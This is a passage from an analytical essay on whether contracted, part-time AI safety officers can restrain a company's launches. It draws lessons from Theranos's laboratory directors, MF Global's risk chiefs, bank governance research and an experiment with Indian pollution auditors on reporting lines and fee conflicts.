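The same brief gives an example of an outsourced chief who refused a request and prevailed. In March 2010, when Osunkwo was new, Aegis was about to acquire another adviser, Harmony Investments, and its managers repeatedly asked him to count Harmony's assets in that year's form. He refused because the deal hadn't closed and Harmony's clients hadn't given the necessary consents, and Aegis filed the form without those assets. This is Osunkwo's version, written for his defense, but he cites dated emails for it.

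He later concluded that the same counting mistake had probably inflated the 2010 form, which he had filed without knowing about the error. He stopped only the error he knew about, though he had the same job and roughly the same standing with the client in both years. This suggests that he lacked knowledge more than power in 2011.

### Theranos had two kinds of laboratory director

In the Osunkwo case the harm was a false number on a form. Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, reported unreliable results to patients, first under a laboratory director who was closely involved and then under one who was hardly ever there.

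US law puts a laboratory director in charge of every clinical laboratory that runs complex tests. The eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* requires the director to ensure that the laboratory reports patient results "only when the system is functioning properly". A director who thinks a machine is faulty therefore has a legal duty to withhold its results, which is a much stronger legal basis for refusing than any contracted AI safety officer has.

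Adam Rosendorff, a pathologist, became Theranos's laboratory director in April 2013. O'Brien, in *What we learned this week in the trial of Elizabeth Holmes*, describes him as closely involved in the laboratory's daily work. He had plenty of opportunity to see that the tests were going wrong, and he raised the problems with the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and the president, Ramesh Balwani. According to Dark Daily, he testified at Holmes's fraud trial in 2021 that he "felt pressured to vouch" for tests he had no confidence in. He left in November 2014, and the company kept testing.

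His replacement was Sunil Dhawan, a dermatologist who had treated Balwani for about 15 years. Fortune (2015) reported that Dhawan had no background in laboratory science but was technically eligible because he was a medical doctor. Balwani told him by email that the time commitment was "very minimal" and that the role would mostly be on-call consulting. Theranos paid him $5,000 a month.

Dhawan testified that he worked "five or 10" hours in total between November 2014 and the following summer. Bloomberg News' *Holmes hired dermatologist when going got rough* reports that he visited twice, couldn't recall ever talking to a laboratory employee, and never saw the Edison, the machine at the center of Theranos's claims. He learned about the technology from Google. Theranos sent him hundreds of documents, including testing procedures and verification forms, and he signed them all "whenever they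 were sent to me".

Federal inspectors came in September 2015. O'Brien reports that Dhawan signed nearly 60 documents on the Saturday before and became a full-time employee the day before they arrived. He was in the room when they walked in, but they hadn't asked him anything by the time someone asked him to step out about an hour later.

Theranos began using one hormone-related test on patients almost fourteen months before its laboratory director approved the validation report, the document meant to establish that the test works. According to *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories, Theranos began using the test on 28 July 2014 and the director approved the report on 19 September 2015. The approval date was a Saturday shortly before the inspection, so the report may well have been one of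 the 60 that Dhawan signed.

Theranos's own rules required the director to sign every procedure before anyone used it, which gave the director something close to a binding veto over each new test. But CMS found that staff had used some procedures without a signature, and nothing stopped the laboratory from going ahead and collecting the signature later. A contracted AI safety officer could easily end up in the same position, with engineers sending her the sign-off form after the launch.

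CMS concluded that the laboratory failed five basic conditions, including the requirements for its director, and that problems in its blood-cell and clotting tests put patients in immediate jeopardy. CMS held Dhawan responsible for all the deficiencies, although Theranos said he no longer had any position there. The next director, Kingshuk Das, voided every Theranos test, as CBS News reports, but only after the inspectors had been through the laboratory.

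### What the two directors do and don't prove

Theranos is an extreme case. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of Holmes and Balwani for defrauding investors (Nguyen (2025), in *USA v. Holmes*). Prosecutors used Dhawan's testimony to argue that the two weren't serious about running a proper laboratory. Holmes's lawyers replied that Dhawan was clearly qualified, and suggested that he did little because Theranos was relying on another contracted director, Lynette Sawyer. Asked about this, Dhawan said he didn't know whom the company was calling. Managers who want a director to stay away will find one, but most companies that hire a part-time AI safety officer probably just want good advice for less money.

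Sawyer's testimony doesn't help the defense much, though. Dark Daily reports that she told the jury she never entered the laboratory while she was co-director. Two part-time directors may even be worse than one if each can assume the other is paying attention.

A full-time officer may not solve the problem, because knowing about a danger isn't enough to stop it. Rosendorff was present at Theranos, knew of the danger and had legal backing, but patients still received the test results. The hormone-related test went into use without an approved validation report while he, not Dhawan, was director.

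Rosendorff's knowledge did matter in the end. O'Brien reports in *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story* that Rosendorff became the first source for the journalist who exposed the company in 2015. Dhawan couldn't have done this, because someone who has never seen the machine has nothing to tell a reporter, a regulator or a board.

### Rules on how thinly a director can spread

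US law allows one person to direct at most five laboratories. A full-time director who divides the time equally would have about 32 hours a month for each. That is around twice what a client gets from an AI safety officer working two days a month, and nearly three times what each of Sizemore's 14 firms would get.

The rules used to be vague about whether the director had to be on site. The director had to be accessible for consultation, but could consult by telephone or electronically. An amendment published in December 2023 requires the director to be on site at least once every six months, with at least four months between the two required visits. The director must also document the visits and show evidence of doing some of a director's work during them.

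This requirement is easy to meet, and Dhawan might have met it. He visited twice in less than a year. If the visits were far enough apart, he would only have needed some paperwork to show that he had acted as a director, and he certainly signed enough documents. The visit rule would catch someone like Sawyer, who never came, but a regulator can count visits much more easily than it can judge whether the visitor looked at anything important.

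Even so, a cap and a visit rule would go further than the AI laws in the previous section, none of which limits how many clients an outside officer can take on or requires her to visit them. A client could put both in the contract. Mondaq similarly recommends that compliance chiefs commit a specific amount of time, based on the client's business and risks.

### The case for outsiders

Many people in the compliance business think the worries about outsourced chiefs are overdone, and they have some good arguments. The most obvious is the one DeLucia gave Financial Planning, that the job now takes a lot of expertise and many firms can't afford a full-time person who has it. Smaller advisers, those with less than $5 billion under management, are the most likely to outsource. If such a firm couldn't hire a part-time expert, it would probably give the title to a manager who already has another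 job.

At Aegis, the chief operating officer was also the acting compliance chief before Osunkwo arrived. According to his brief, she also supplied the asset figure for the March 2010 form, which he later thought was probably overstated. If he was right, a senior manager with access to the client accounts had missed the counting mistake too. Osunkwo, the outsider, at least kept Harmony out of the total.

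Outsiders also see many firms. Sizemore described putting one client in touch with another that was good at handling options and could help answer its questions. This breadth could also help with AI. If several of an officer's clients use the same vendor's model and it starts making strange decisions at one of them, she can check the others that week, whereas an employee of any one of them might not find out for months. Her confidentiality clauses would limit what she could tell the other clients, but she would still know where to look.

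Sizemore also thinks an outsider brings some independence that is hard to get from an employee. But an outsider who depends on the client's fee may be less independent than she looks.

Defenders can also point out that relatively few advisers have public disclosures tied to compliance failures, even among those whose chief serves many firms. This is the only evidence on outcomes, and it counts for something, because if overstretched chiefs were causing disasters, some would be public. But it's fairly weak. DeLucia, who has worked as an outsourced chief since 2014, pointed out that a firm with a clean public record can still get a private deficiency letter from the SEC listing many problems to fix. Small firms may also have fewer problems to disclose whoever their chief is, and public disclosures only include failures that somebody caught.

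Firms seem satisfied with their outsourced arrangements. DeLucia said even large ones are keeping or expanding them, often alongside their own compliance staff. The SEC may also be less worried than it was. After the alert, it required advisers to disclose when a third party paid their compliance chief, but that information is no longer publicly visible.

The argument about small firms is convincing. A part-time expert is probably better than no expert, and may well be better than an operating chief who takes on the role as a second title. But defenders of outsourcing mostly address whether a firm complies better with an outsourced chief than it otherwise would, and say much less about whether that chief would hear about a particular bad decision in the week before it happens.

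### When the system keeps changing

That week matters more for AI than for investment advice or blood tests. An adviser files its Form ADV once a year, and a laboratory may run a test for years after validating it, but a company can change an AI system at any time. The lender's engineers might rewrite the agent's instructions, connect it to a new source of income data a week later, and raise the limit on loans it can approve alone the week after that. The vendor might replace the underlying model without telling anyone. Any of these changes could bring back the seasonal-worker problem after the officer had signed off on a version that didn't have it.

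Suppose the officer works two days a month, evenly spaced, so about every ten working days. If a bad update goes live just after she leaves, it runs for two weeks before she can notice it. If the agent decides 100 applications a day (another made-up figure), about 1,000 people will have received a decision by then. If she works both days at the start of the month, the number is closer to 2,000. Both totals assume she spots the problem on her first day back, when she also has to chair a committee.

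A full-time officer would do better, but perhaps not by as much as it seems. She would hear about more of the changes over lunch and could look at the results the next morning. But nobody, full-time or not, would notice an unannounced change by the vendor without running tests.

It would help both kinds of officer to tie reviews to changes in the system instead of fixed dates. The lender could keep a fixed set of old loan applications, including plenty from seasonal workers, and run the agent on them automatically before every update and once a day in between. The daily run might catch changes that the vendor hadn't announced. If the agent's decisions changed by more than an agreed amount, the update would wait, or the agent would hand its work back to the staff, until the officer had looked at the results. Most updates would pass without taking any of her time, leaving her sixteen hours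 for the ones that didn't.

This wouldn't catch everything, because the tests only cover problems that somebody thought of. The first version of the agent reached its final week before anyone thought about seasonal workers. The officer would still need to browse the test results and decision logs, using her own login so that she didn't have to ask the head of lending for a sample. The lender would also need to stop engineers from avoiding tests by labelling a change as too minor, which would be similar to how some federal agencies relabelled their systems as not high-impact.

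An on-site employee would also help. Venable, a law firm, suggests that advisers keep an in-house compliance chief and hire outside experts to support that person, which is nearly the reverse of outsourcing the job. Venable has a commercial interest here, since its article also lists services an outside firm could provide. A mid-sized lender may not have anyone suited to lead AI safety, but it could ask an engineer or risk employee to watch the tests every day and call the contractor when something looks wrong.

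The arrangement then depends on that person calling. Theranos hired Dhawan to be on call, and by his account hardly anyone called. An employee who reports to the head of lending may well hesitate to call in the week of a launch, so the lender should set up its tests to alert the officer directly whenever one fails.

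## Does it matter whom the officer reports to?

An officer can't easily restrain people who can dismiss her, such as a head of lending or a chief executive who wants to launch the system. Some business ethicists therefore want the board of directors to hire the officer, hear from her directly and be the only body that can dismiss her.

Research on banks and one well-documented bankruptcy suggest that a reporting line to the board probably helps, mostly because a manager then has a harder time suppressing a warning or removing the person who gave it. It helps much less if the directors don't believe the warning.

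### Why the board?

A chief executive rarely has to order an officer to keep quiet, because the officer knows who will decide whether to renew her contract. She might tell the lender that the results for seasonal workers need "monitoring after launch" and half believe it. Joseph Burke, a law professor and compliance officer, quotes Stephanie Gallagher on compliance chiefs who report to the people under investigation. Such a chief has a potential interest in the outcome, and even the appearance of one may damage her credibility.

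Directors are usually in a better position to hear bad news about a product because most of them didn't build it and won't get a bonus for launching it on time. They can also overrule the chief executive, which nobody else in the company can do.

The proposal combines three powers that a company could easily separate. If the board hires the officer, the chief executive can't pick someone agreeable. If only the board can dismiss her, she is less likely to lose her job for objecting. If she speaks to the directors herself, nobody can soften her message first. A company might let its officer present to the board every quarter but let the chief executive end her contract. It would then have adopted only the third power, and she may well understate her objections to keep her job.

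According to KPMG, Swiss rules already make a bank's governing body responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer. After Enron collapsed, US law similarly put board audit committees in charge of hiring outside auditors.

### Risk chiefs in the 2007–2008 banking crisis

The most direct test of reporting lines comes from banks, where a chief risk officer is supposed to stop traders and lenders from taking dangerous risks. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) collected data on how 372 US banks were governed in 2006. They looked at the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, the worst part of the crisis.

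Only 85 of the banks, mostly larger ones, published enough detail to study the reporting line. The risk chief reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 presumably had no risk chief or had one who reported to someone else, such as the finance chief.

Aebi and colleagues estimated that banks whose risk chief reported to the board had stock returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than those of the 72 other banks, depending on the model, after adjusting for size, capital, type of business and other features of governance. Banks where the risk chief reported to the chief executive did 28 to 37 points worse. Over the period, $100 of shares in the average bank among the 85 fell to about $74. On the lowest estimates, $100 of shares in a similar bank would have fallen to $98 if its risk chief reported to the board and $46 if the risk chief reported to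 the chief executive. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

These effects are suspiciously large. They depend on 13 banks, and the models adjust for a dozen or more other variables, so a couple of unusual banks could account for much of the gap. All six banks where the risk chief reported to the chief executive also had the risk chief on the executive board, so the post wasn't a junior one. Being on the executive board made no clear difference to returns.

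Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied a similar question with more data, using 72 listed bank holding companies that together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each company yearly on six things: whether it had a risk chief, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid people, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than average. The score measures the risk chief's standing and the board's attention to risk, but not whom the risk chief reports to.

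Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, companies whose score was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, had tail risk 5% to 13% lower the following year. At the top of that range, the average loss on those days would be about 4.1% instead of the typical 4.7%, which is a useful but not dramatic difference. Companies with higher scores before the crisis had 11% lower tail risk during the crisis years, as well as fewer bad loans and better returns. Ellul and Yerramilli warn readers to be "very cautious" about the size of the crisis effects.

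### Did the risk officers make the banks safer?

A cautious bank might give its risk chief a high rank and a line to the board, and also avoid bad mortgages. It would then have done well in 2008 even if the risk chief had done nothing. Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines. But they acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could have influenced both, and they had no statistical method to rule it out.

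Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that caution is a lasting trait of particular banks. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next eleven years, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. If they had only lacked good risk officers, one would expect the crisis to have made them hire some.

They also compared each company with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on traits that never change. A company's tail risk still tended to be lower after its score rose. This is better evidence that risk officers matter, although a new chief executive might make the company more cautious and promote the risk officer in the same year. Further tests suggested that changes like this couldn't explain the whole effect. Powerful risk officers probably reduce risk somewhat, but the evidence that the reporting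 line itself matters is weaker because it comes from only 13 banks.

Bank risk chiefs also have some advantages over outsourced AI safety executives. They are mostly full-time employees with staff and decades of data on loans and bonds. A contractor who works two days a month would probably benefit less from the same reporting line.

### What compliance officers report about their own jobs

Evidence on compliance officers is mostly self-reported. *Half of Compliance Officers Have Anxiety* (Gaskin, 2025) describes a survey of more than 300 compliance professionals by Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication. Those who reported to the legal department or general counsel, the company's top lawyer, were more than twice as likely to call their reporting structure ineffective as those in other common arrangements. Burke reports that 27% of those who reported to legal called it ineffective.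 One respondent said, "when in dispute, Legal wins by default".

This matters because the arrangement is common. Burke cites 2024 figures from the recruiter BarkerGilmore showing that 53% of compliance chiefs at public companies reported to the general counsel, 30% to the chief executive and 1% to the board. (The published shares total 90%.) At private companies, 43% reported to the general counsel and 43% to the chief executive.

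The survey is weak evidence of whether these officers could stop anything. People who are unhappy at work may blame the reporting structure, and companies that don't care about compliance may be more likely to put it under legal. Compliance officers also have a professional interest in more independence. And only 27% of officers under legal called the arrangement ineffective.

The respondents were most satisfied when they reported to the chief executive or the board, which Gaskin treats as one group. Among the banks, however, reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the board were associated with opposite results. Reporting to the chief executive may be pleasant and usually give an officer influence, but fail when the chief executive wants to take the risk. A compliance officer might work for years without facing that conflict, and would reasonably say in a survey that the arrangement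 works.

There is also a reasonable case for reporting to the general counsel. Ben Heineman, formerly General Electric's top lawyer, argued in 2010 that unwelcome advice could carry more weight coming from a strong general counsel whom the chief executive trusts than from a separate compliance chief. Burke replies that few companies have such a lawyer, and that the two jobs can conflict. A compliance chief may want to report a problem to the authorities while the general counsel wants to keep quiet until there is more evidence. The lender's general counsel might likewise prefer that nobody write down the figures for seasonal workers.

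Boozang and Glynn (2018), in *The Role and Place of Compliance Within Life Sciences*, think a particular place on the organization chart is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for independence but makes it more likely. A drug industry compliance group paid for their work, although they say it had no control over the content. Interviews with 40 ethics and compliance officers suggest that a title alone doesn't bring much influence. Diepenbrock (2017), in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*, reports that many had to work to be taken seriously by colleagues and some avoided the word "ethics" altogether.

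### MF Global's risk chief warned the board

MF Global, a large futures broker, went bankrupt on 31 October 2011, leaving a $1.6 billion shortfall in its customers' accounts. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2012) held more than fifty interviews and examined 243,000 documents to find out why. They worked for the Republican majority and were investigating Jon Corzine, a former Democratic senator, so their judgments of him may be harsh. But much of their account of the risk chiefs comes from board minutes, emails and timelines that the risk chiefs supplied.

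Corzine became chairman and chief executive in March 2010, when the company was losing money. One of his remedies was to buy bonds issued by Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and later Belgium. MF Global used the bonds as collateral for loans that lasted until the bonds matured. It could immediately book as profit the difference between the interest on the bonds and the cost of the loans. But if the bonds fell in price, or lenders began to doubt MF Global itself, the company would have to hand over more cash at short notice.

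The chief risk officer was Michael Roseman, whom MF Global had hired in 2008 after a trader lost $141 million overnight. Roseman (2012), in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman*, told Congress that he and Corzine disagreed about the danger of default but settled on a $1 billion limit in the summer of 2010. By mid-September the positions had reached $1.5 billion to $2 billion, and Corzine wanted more. Roseman told him they would have to consult the board, because the bonds were becoming large relative to the risk the directors had approved.

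Roseman therefore had something like the power to delay, and he used it. The directors heard about the risks and raised the limit to $4 billion. That same month, Corzine hired a search firm to find a new chief risk officer.

In November Corzine wanted $4.75 billion. Roseman showed the directors what could happen if lenders demanded more cash on all the bonds at once. Some directors said this wasn't plausible, and the board approved the increase on condition that it would look at the limits again early in 2011. Also in November, Corzine told Roseman that he would report to Bradley Abelow, the chief operating officer, instead of directly to the board. Abelow had been Corzine's chief of staff when Corzine was governor of New Jersey. In January Corzine replaced Roseman with Michael Stockman, who also reported to Abelow.

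| Date | Limit on the bonds | The risk chief's view |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2010 | $1 billion | Roseman warned about default, then agreed |
| September 2010 | $4 billion | Roseman raised concerns and insisted on asking the board |
| November 2010 | $4.75 billion | Roseman warned of default and a cash shortage |
| March 2011 | $5.8 billion | Stockman supported the increase |
| June 2011 | $8.5 billion | Stockman agreed if there was enough cash for a crisis |
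| August 2011 | Board capped the positions | Stockman opposed any increase and wanted to hedge |

Roseman's original reporting line is somewhat unclear. The staff, relying on a letter from his lawyer, said he had reported directly to the board. Roseman testified that when he joined the company he reported to the chief executive and gave the board regular reports. Either way, he had access to the directors before November 2010 and used it.

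The timing looks like retaliation but doesn't prove it, since new chief executives often replace senior people and Corzine had also changed the finance chief. His spokesman dismissed a bankruptcy trustee's separate report on the collapse as "Monday morning quarterbacking", according to The Forward's *Jon Corzine Slammed in Report on Collapse of MF Global*. The spokesman also said Corzine had acted with board oversight, which is true of the big increases in the table.

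### Would a stronger line to the board have saved it?

It probably wouldn't have stopped the early increases. The board heard Roseman in person in November and approved the higher limit anyway. When he explained the trouble to Congress, Roseman pointed to how the company governed such concentrated risks, resistance to his stress scenarios, and whether the company had enough capital and cash for its strategy, rather than to a lack of information.

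Protection from dismissal might have mattered more. The directors had agreed to review the limits again early in 2011. If nobody but the directors could have removed Roseman, he would presumably have returned with the same scenarios and several more months of bad news from Europe. Instead they heard from Stockman, who had been in the job for about two months. He estimated that the company might have to find $297 million to $761 million in extra cash, but he called the trade a "unique opportunity" and supported a higher limit.

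By July Stockman opposed any further increase and wanted the company to hedge, which means making trades that would pay out if the bonds fell. But by then eight months had passed since Roseman's warning, and the limit had risen by almost 80%. In August the bonds came to about four and a half times the company's equity. The board decided that hedging cost too much and chose to wait for the bonds to mature. The company failed less than three months later.

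Corzine also made it harder for the directors to disagree with him. Before the June increase, when the directors asked to meet without management, he said outside the room that if they didn't think he was the "right guy", maybe they should find someone else. Stockman heard from a colleague that Corzine made a similar remark to the directors themselves in August. These remarks turned an argument about a bond limit into one about whether to keep him as chief executive. Directors may let a risk chief lose an argument about risk if winning it could mean having to find a new chief executive. Something similar could happen at an AI company if the founder treats a delayed launch as a personal defeat.

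Stockman (2012), the risk chief, testified that he also had no formal responsibility for managing the risk of running out of cash, although his staff of about 60 analyzed it. Both risk chiefs raised the issue anyway. A contracted safety officer whose agreement covers "AI policy" but not product launches would find it harder to raise concerns about a launch, since the chief executive could tell the board that it was outside the officer's job.

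### The case against a board line

Most directors are part-timers themselves. At the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, some of the largest in America, the board committees responsible for risk met about five times a year on average, and 69% of the time they had no independent director who had worked in finance. A mid-sized lender's board may have no one who can tell a serious flaw in an AI agent from a statistical quirk, and it will tend to trust the executive it sees most often.

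Creating a committee doesn't automatically fix this. Aebi and colleagues found that, other things equal, banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse in the crisis unless the committee met often. Their main estimate implies that the committee had to meet more than six times a year for the bank to do as well as one without a committee. That number shouldn't be taken literally, but a committee that seldom meets may well give everyone the impression that somebody else is watching.

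Directors also answer to shareholders, who may want the risk. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some statistical models did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to increase shareholder wealth by taking risks that later went wrong. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between strong risk management and share returns in normal years, so investors give directors little reason to back a cautious officer until a crisis. The lender's shareholders would lose money if a scandal hurt the company, but not if the agent wrongly declined a fruit picker and nobody noticed.

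Competence may matter more than independence. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, describe their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards had smaller losses in the financial crisis. Aebi and colleagues found no such benefit in the United States from directors with a finance background, so it isn't clear which kind of competence helps. Still, a board probably couldn't use a warning that none of its members understood.

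The most practical objection to having the officer report to the board is that she may learn less. She depends on engineers to tell her that a test looked odd or that someone changed the agent's instructions. If they think she passes everything on to the directors, they may say less, and a contractor who is there two days a month has little time to earn their trust. Managers can also keep her out of the planning meetings where she would have heard about the launch.

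This is a good reason for her to work with engineers and managers every time she is in the building, but it doesn't justify giving those managers the power to dismiss her. She can take day-to-day direction from the head of engineering and still have a contract that only the board can end.

### What a contractor's route to the board would need

A contractor most likely reports to whoever hired her, usually the chief executive or another senior manager. Under the arrangements some AI providers sell, she can reach the directors only at scheduled times, and perhaps only through the manager she may need to complain about.

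Boozang and Glynn list ten elements of independence, several of which would suit a contractor. These include access to information as events happen, direct access to decision-makers, authority to approve how the company resolves a compliance problem, and access to an independent lawyer when necessary. They also want the officer's pay arranged so that it doesn't impede her independence, which is harder when the client pays her fee.

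The lender's board could start by signing the contract itself and naming one non-executive director as the officer's contact. Only a board vote should be able to end the contract, narrow her duties or change her reporting line. Corzine changed Roseman's reporting line simply by telling him. Before voting to end the contract, the board should hear from her without the chief executive in the room.

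She should be able to call the named director on any day and send the directors her own memo, unsummarized, with the test results attached. The director would need enough technical knowledge to question her, or a small budget for an outside expert. Otherwise the board would have to choose between her word and the head of lending's, as MF Global's directors had to choose between Roseman and the people who called his scenarios implausible.

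The contract also has to hold the launch while this happens. If the agent can go live on Monday and the board meets in three weeks, her call to the director achieves little. The lender could give her the power to delay by agreeing that her written objection pauses the launch until the board has heard her and voted, with a limit of perhaps ten working days. A larger company might give the job to a board safety committee, as OpenAI has done, but a mid-sized lender could manage with one director and a conference call.

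Reporting to the board doesn't work if the chief executive owns the company and appoints the directors. The directors would then answer to the person who wants the launch, and the officer would need someone outside the company, such as the bank that finances its loans, to care about her objection.

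## Does being paid by the company change the verdict?

Even if only the board can dismiss a safety officer, the company whose launch she is judging still pays her. There is strong evidence that this kind of arrangement can corrupt a verdict. The best evidence is an experiment with pollution auditors in India, who stopped hiding most violations once the factories no longer chose or paid them. But the experimenters changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the source of the money alone.

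A contractor on a flat monthly fee may find it easier to refuse a launch than an employee would, because she has other clients. She loses that advantage if she also earns money from the launch.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory picks and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send their report to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator can fine the factory, close it or cut off its electricity.

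The scheme had decent safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

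With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the system for a random half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The experiment covered the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other plants carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
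- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked some plants that were still audited under the old system. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the re-checked readings were over the limit, and 29% were over the limit but had been reported as passes, so the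 auditors were hiding roughly two violations in three.

The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (fifteen in the second year), and they reported more violations at plants that hadn't hired them. This suggests that the firms' honesty depended heavily on the terms they worked under. A company that carefully interviews its safety officer for integrity may still not get candor if her contract punishes it.

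Plants under the new system also polluted moderately less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Part of that gap came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

However, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and Duflo and colleagues think this is because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. Honest reports changed the factories' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. A better fee arrangement could likewise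 make the lender's officer more candid about the seasonal workers, but the agent would still go live if the directors ignored her.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from ending payment by the plant. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. If auditors had been paid from the pool but plants had still chosen them, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business. If the fee had stayed at 24,000 rupees, a randomly assigned auditor couldn't have afforded to measure everything. Without re-checks, auditors would probably have just kept the extra money from a higher fee.

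Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the researchers began paying for accuracy. Audit firms whose work the engineers had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized that a re-check could happen there too. Neither comparison was randomized, but both suggest that checking the auditors accounted for some of the improvement in accuracy.

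A pollution reading is much easier to check than a safety officer's judgement, because a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. But if the officer stops the lending agent, nobody finds out how many seasonal workers it would have wrongly declined. She can be overcautious, or careless but lucky, for years, and the client may not be able to tell.

The factories also had a reason to look for lenient auditors, because the law required them to buy an audit and many would have failed an honest one. The lender may not have that reason, since no law requires it to hire an AI safety officer. If it hires one anyway, it is more likely to want her real opinion. That is less true if it hired her to reassure investors or large customers, because it then needs to show that it has a safety officer more than it needs her advice.

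The experiment also casts doubt on the theory that an outside professional's reputation keeps her honest. Concern for her reputation pushes an adviser to deliver what the person choosing her wants, which in Gujarat was usually a clean report. The same researchers did find some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. A few clients will presumably pay extra for a strict safety officer too, but probably not the ones that most need stopping.

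### Fees for completing a deal

The Gujarat auditors were formally paid whether or not the plant passed. A success fee is a more direct temptation, because the adviser loses it if the deal or launch doesn't happen. Investment banks that advise companies on acquisitions have long charged success fees.

Rau (2000), in *Investment bank market share, contingent fee payments*, studied the banks that advised buyers in US takeovers. In mergers, 39% of the average bank's fee was due only if the deal went through. In tender offers, where the buyer asks the target's shareholders directly to sell their shares, the figure was 66%. The tender-offer figure was highest, at 73%, for the five banks with the most business.

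Rau found that a bank's market share rose with the percentage of its past deals that it had completed, and had no relation to how the buyers' shares had performed afterwards. The leading banks completed about the same proportion of deals whether the buyer's share price rose or fell on the announcement. If banks accepted such terms because they were confident of finding good deals, one would expect clients to return to banks whose past deals had worked out well, and Rau found no sign of this.

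Buyers in tender offers did worse over the following year when they used banks that took more of their fees on completion, but there was no such link in mergers. Rau suggests that banks have less incentive to finish a merger because less of their fee depends on completion. A small success fee might therefore do little harm, though he didn't test how large it would have to be to cause problems.

The fees may not have caused the bad tender offers. A chief executive determined to buy a company at any price will readily promise the bank a large bonus for completing the purchase, and will also tend to overpay, even if the bank gives good advice. Some clients may hire a bank only to get the deal done and ignore its opinion on the price. But Robert Campeau, a property developer, partly credited his bankers' advice for his decision to raise his bid for Federated Department Stores by $500 million.

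A safety officer should worry about success fees more than a banker does. Clients hire bankers largely to complete deals, so paying them on completion makes some sense. The lender hired its officer partly to tell it when not to go ahead, so a success fee would reward her for neglecting that part of her job.

### Whom do pay consultants try to please?

About 90% of large US public companies hire consultants to advise on the chief executive's pay. These consultants are in roughly the same position as a safety officer with an advisory role, because they give an opinion, the board decides, and the chief executive has a strong interest in the answer. Critics suspect that consultants recommend generous pay to get hired again. Warren Buffett asked in 2017 what consultant would get another assignment after recommending pay in the bottom quarter.

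Some evidence supports him. The Cambridge working paper *Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay?* (Chu, Faasse and Rau, 2014) examined more than 1,000 US companies from 2006 to 2012. It found that median CEO pay was 12.9% lower where only the board had hired a consultant than at similar companies where management had hired one as well. *Compensation consultants lead to higher CEO pay* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2014) adds that a company that hired its first consultant was less likely to replace that consultant the next year if the chief executive's pay had risen.

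Here too, it is hard to tell whether the second consultant caused the higher pay, because a chief executive with enough influence to bring one in could probably have got a raise anyway. The more cautious 2018 journal version of the paper concludes that some companies probably used consultants to justify excessive pay and others used them to set pay sensibly.

Other researchers have found that wanting repeat business can make consultants more careful. Chacon, Gordon and Yore (2025), in *Compensation Consultants*, studied large and mid-sized US public companies from 2007 to 2014. More than one in five companies changed consultants each year, and in nearly 90% of cases the board, not management, had hired the consultant. Boards were more likely to drop a consultant when the chief executive's pay was far from the level expected for such a company, especially when it was too high, so consultants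 who wanted to keep the work had a reason to recommend appropriate pay. After the change, pay fell by about $214,000 for chief executives who had been overpaid.

This discipline was weaker where the chief executive had more power over the board. So a fee from the company can make an adviser stricter or more lenient, depending on who decides whether to rehire her. If the lender's board decides and wants honest warnings, the officer's wish to keep the contract could make her stricter.

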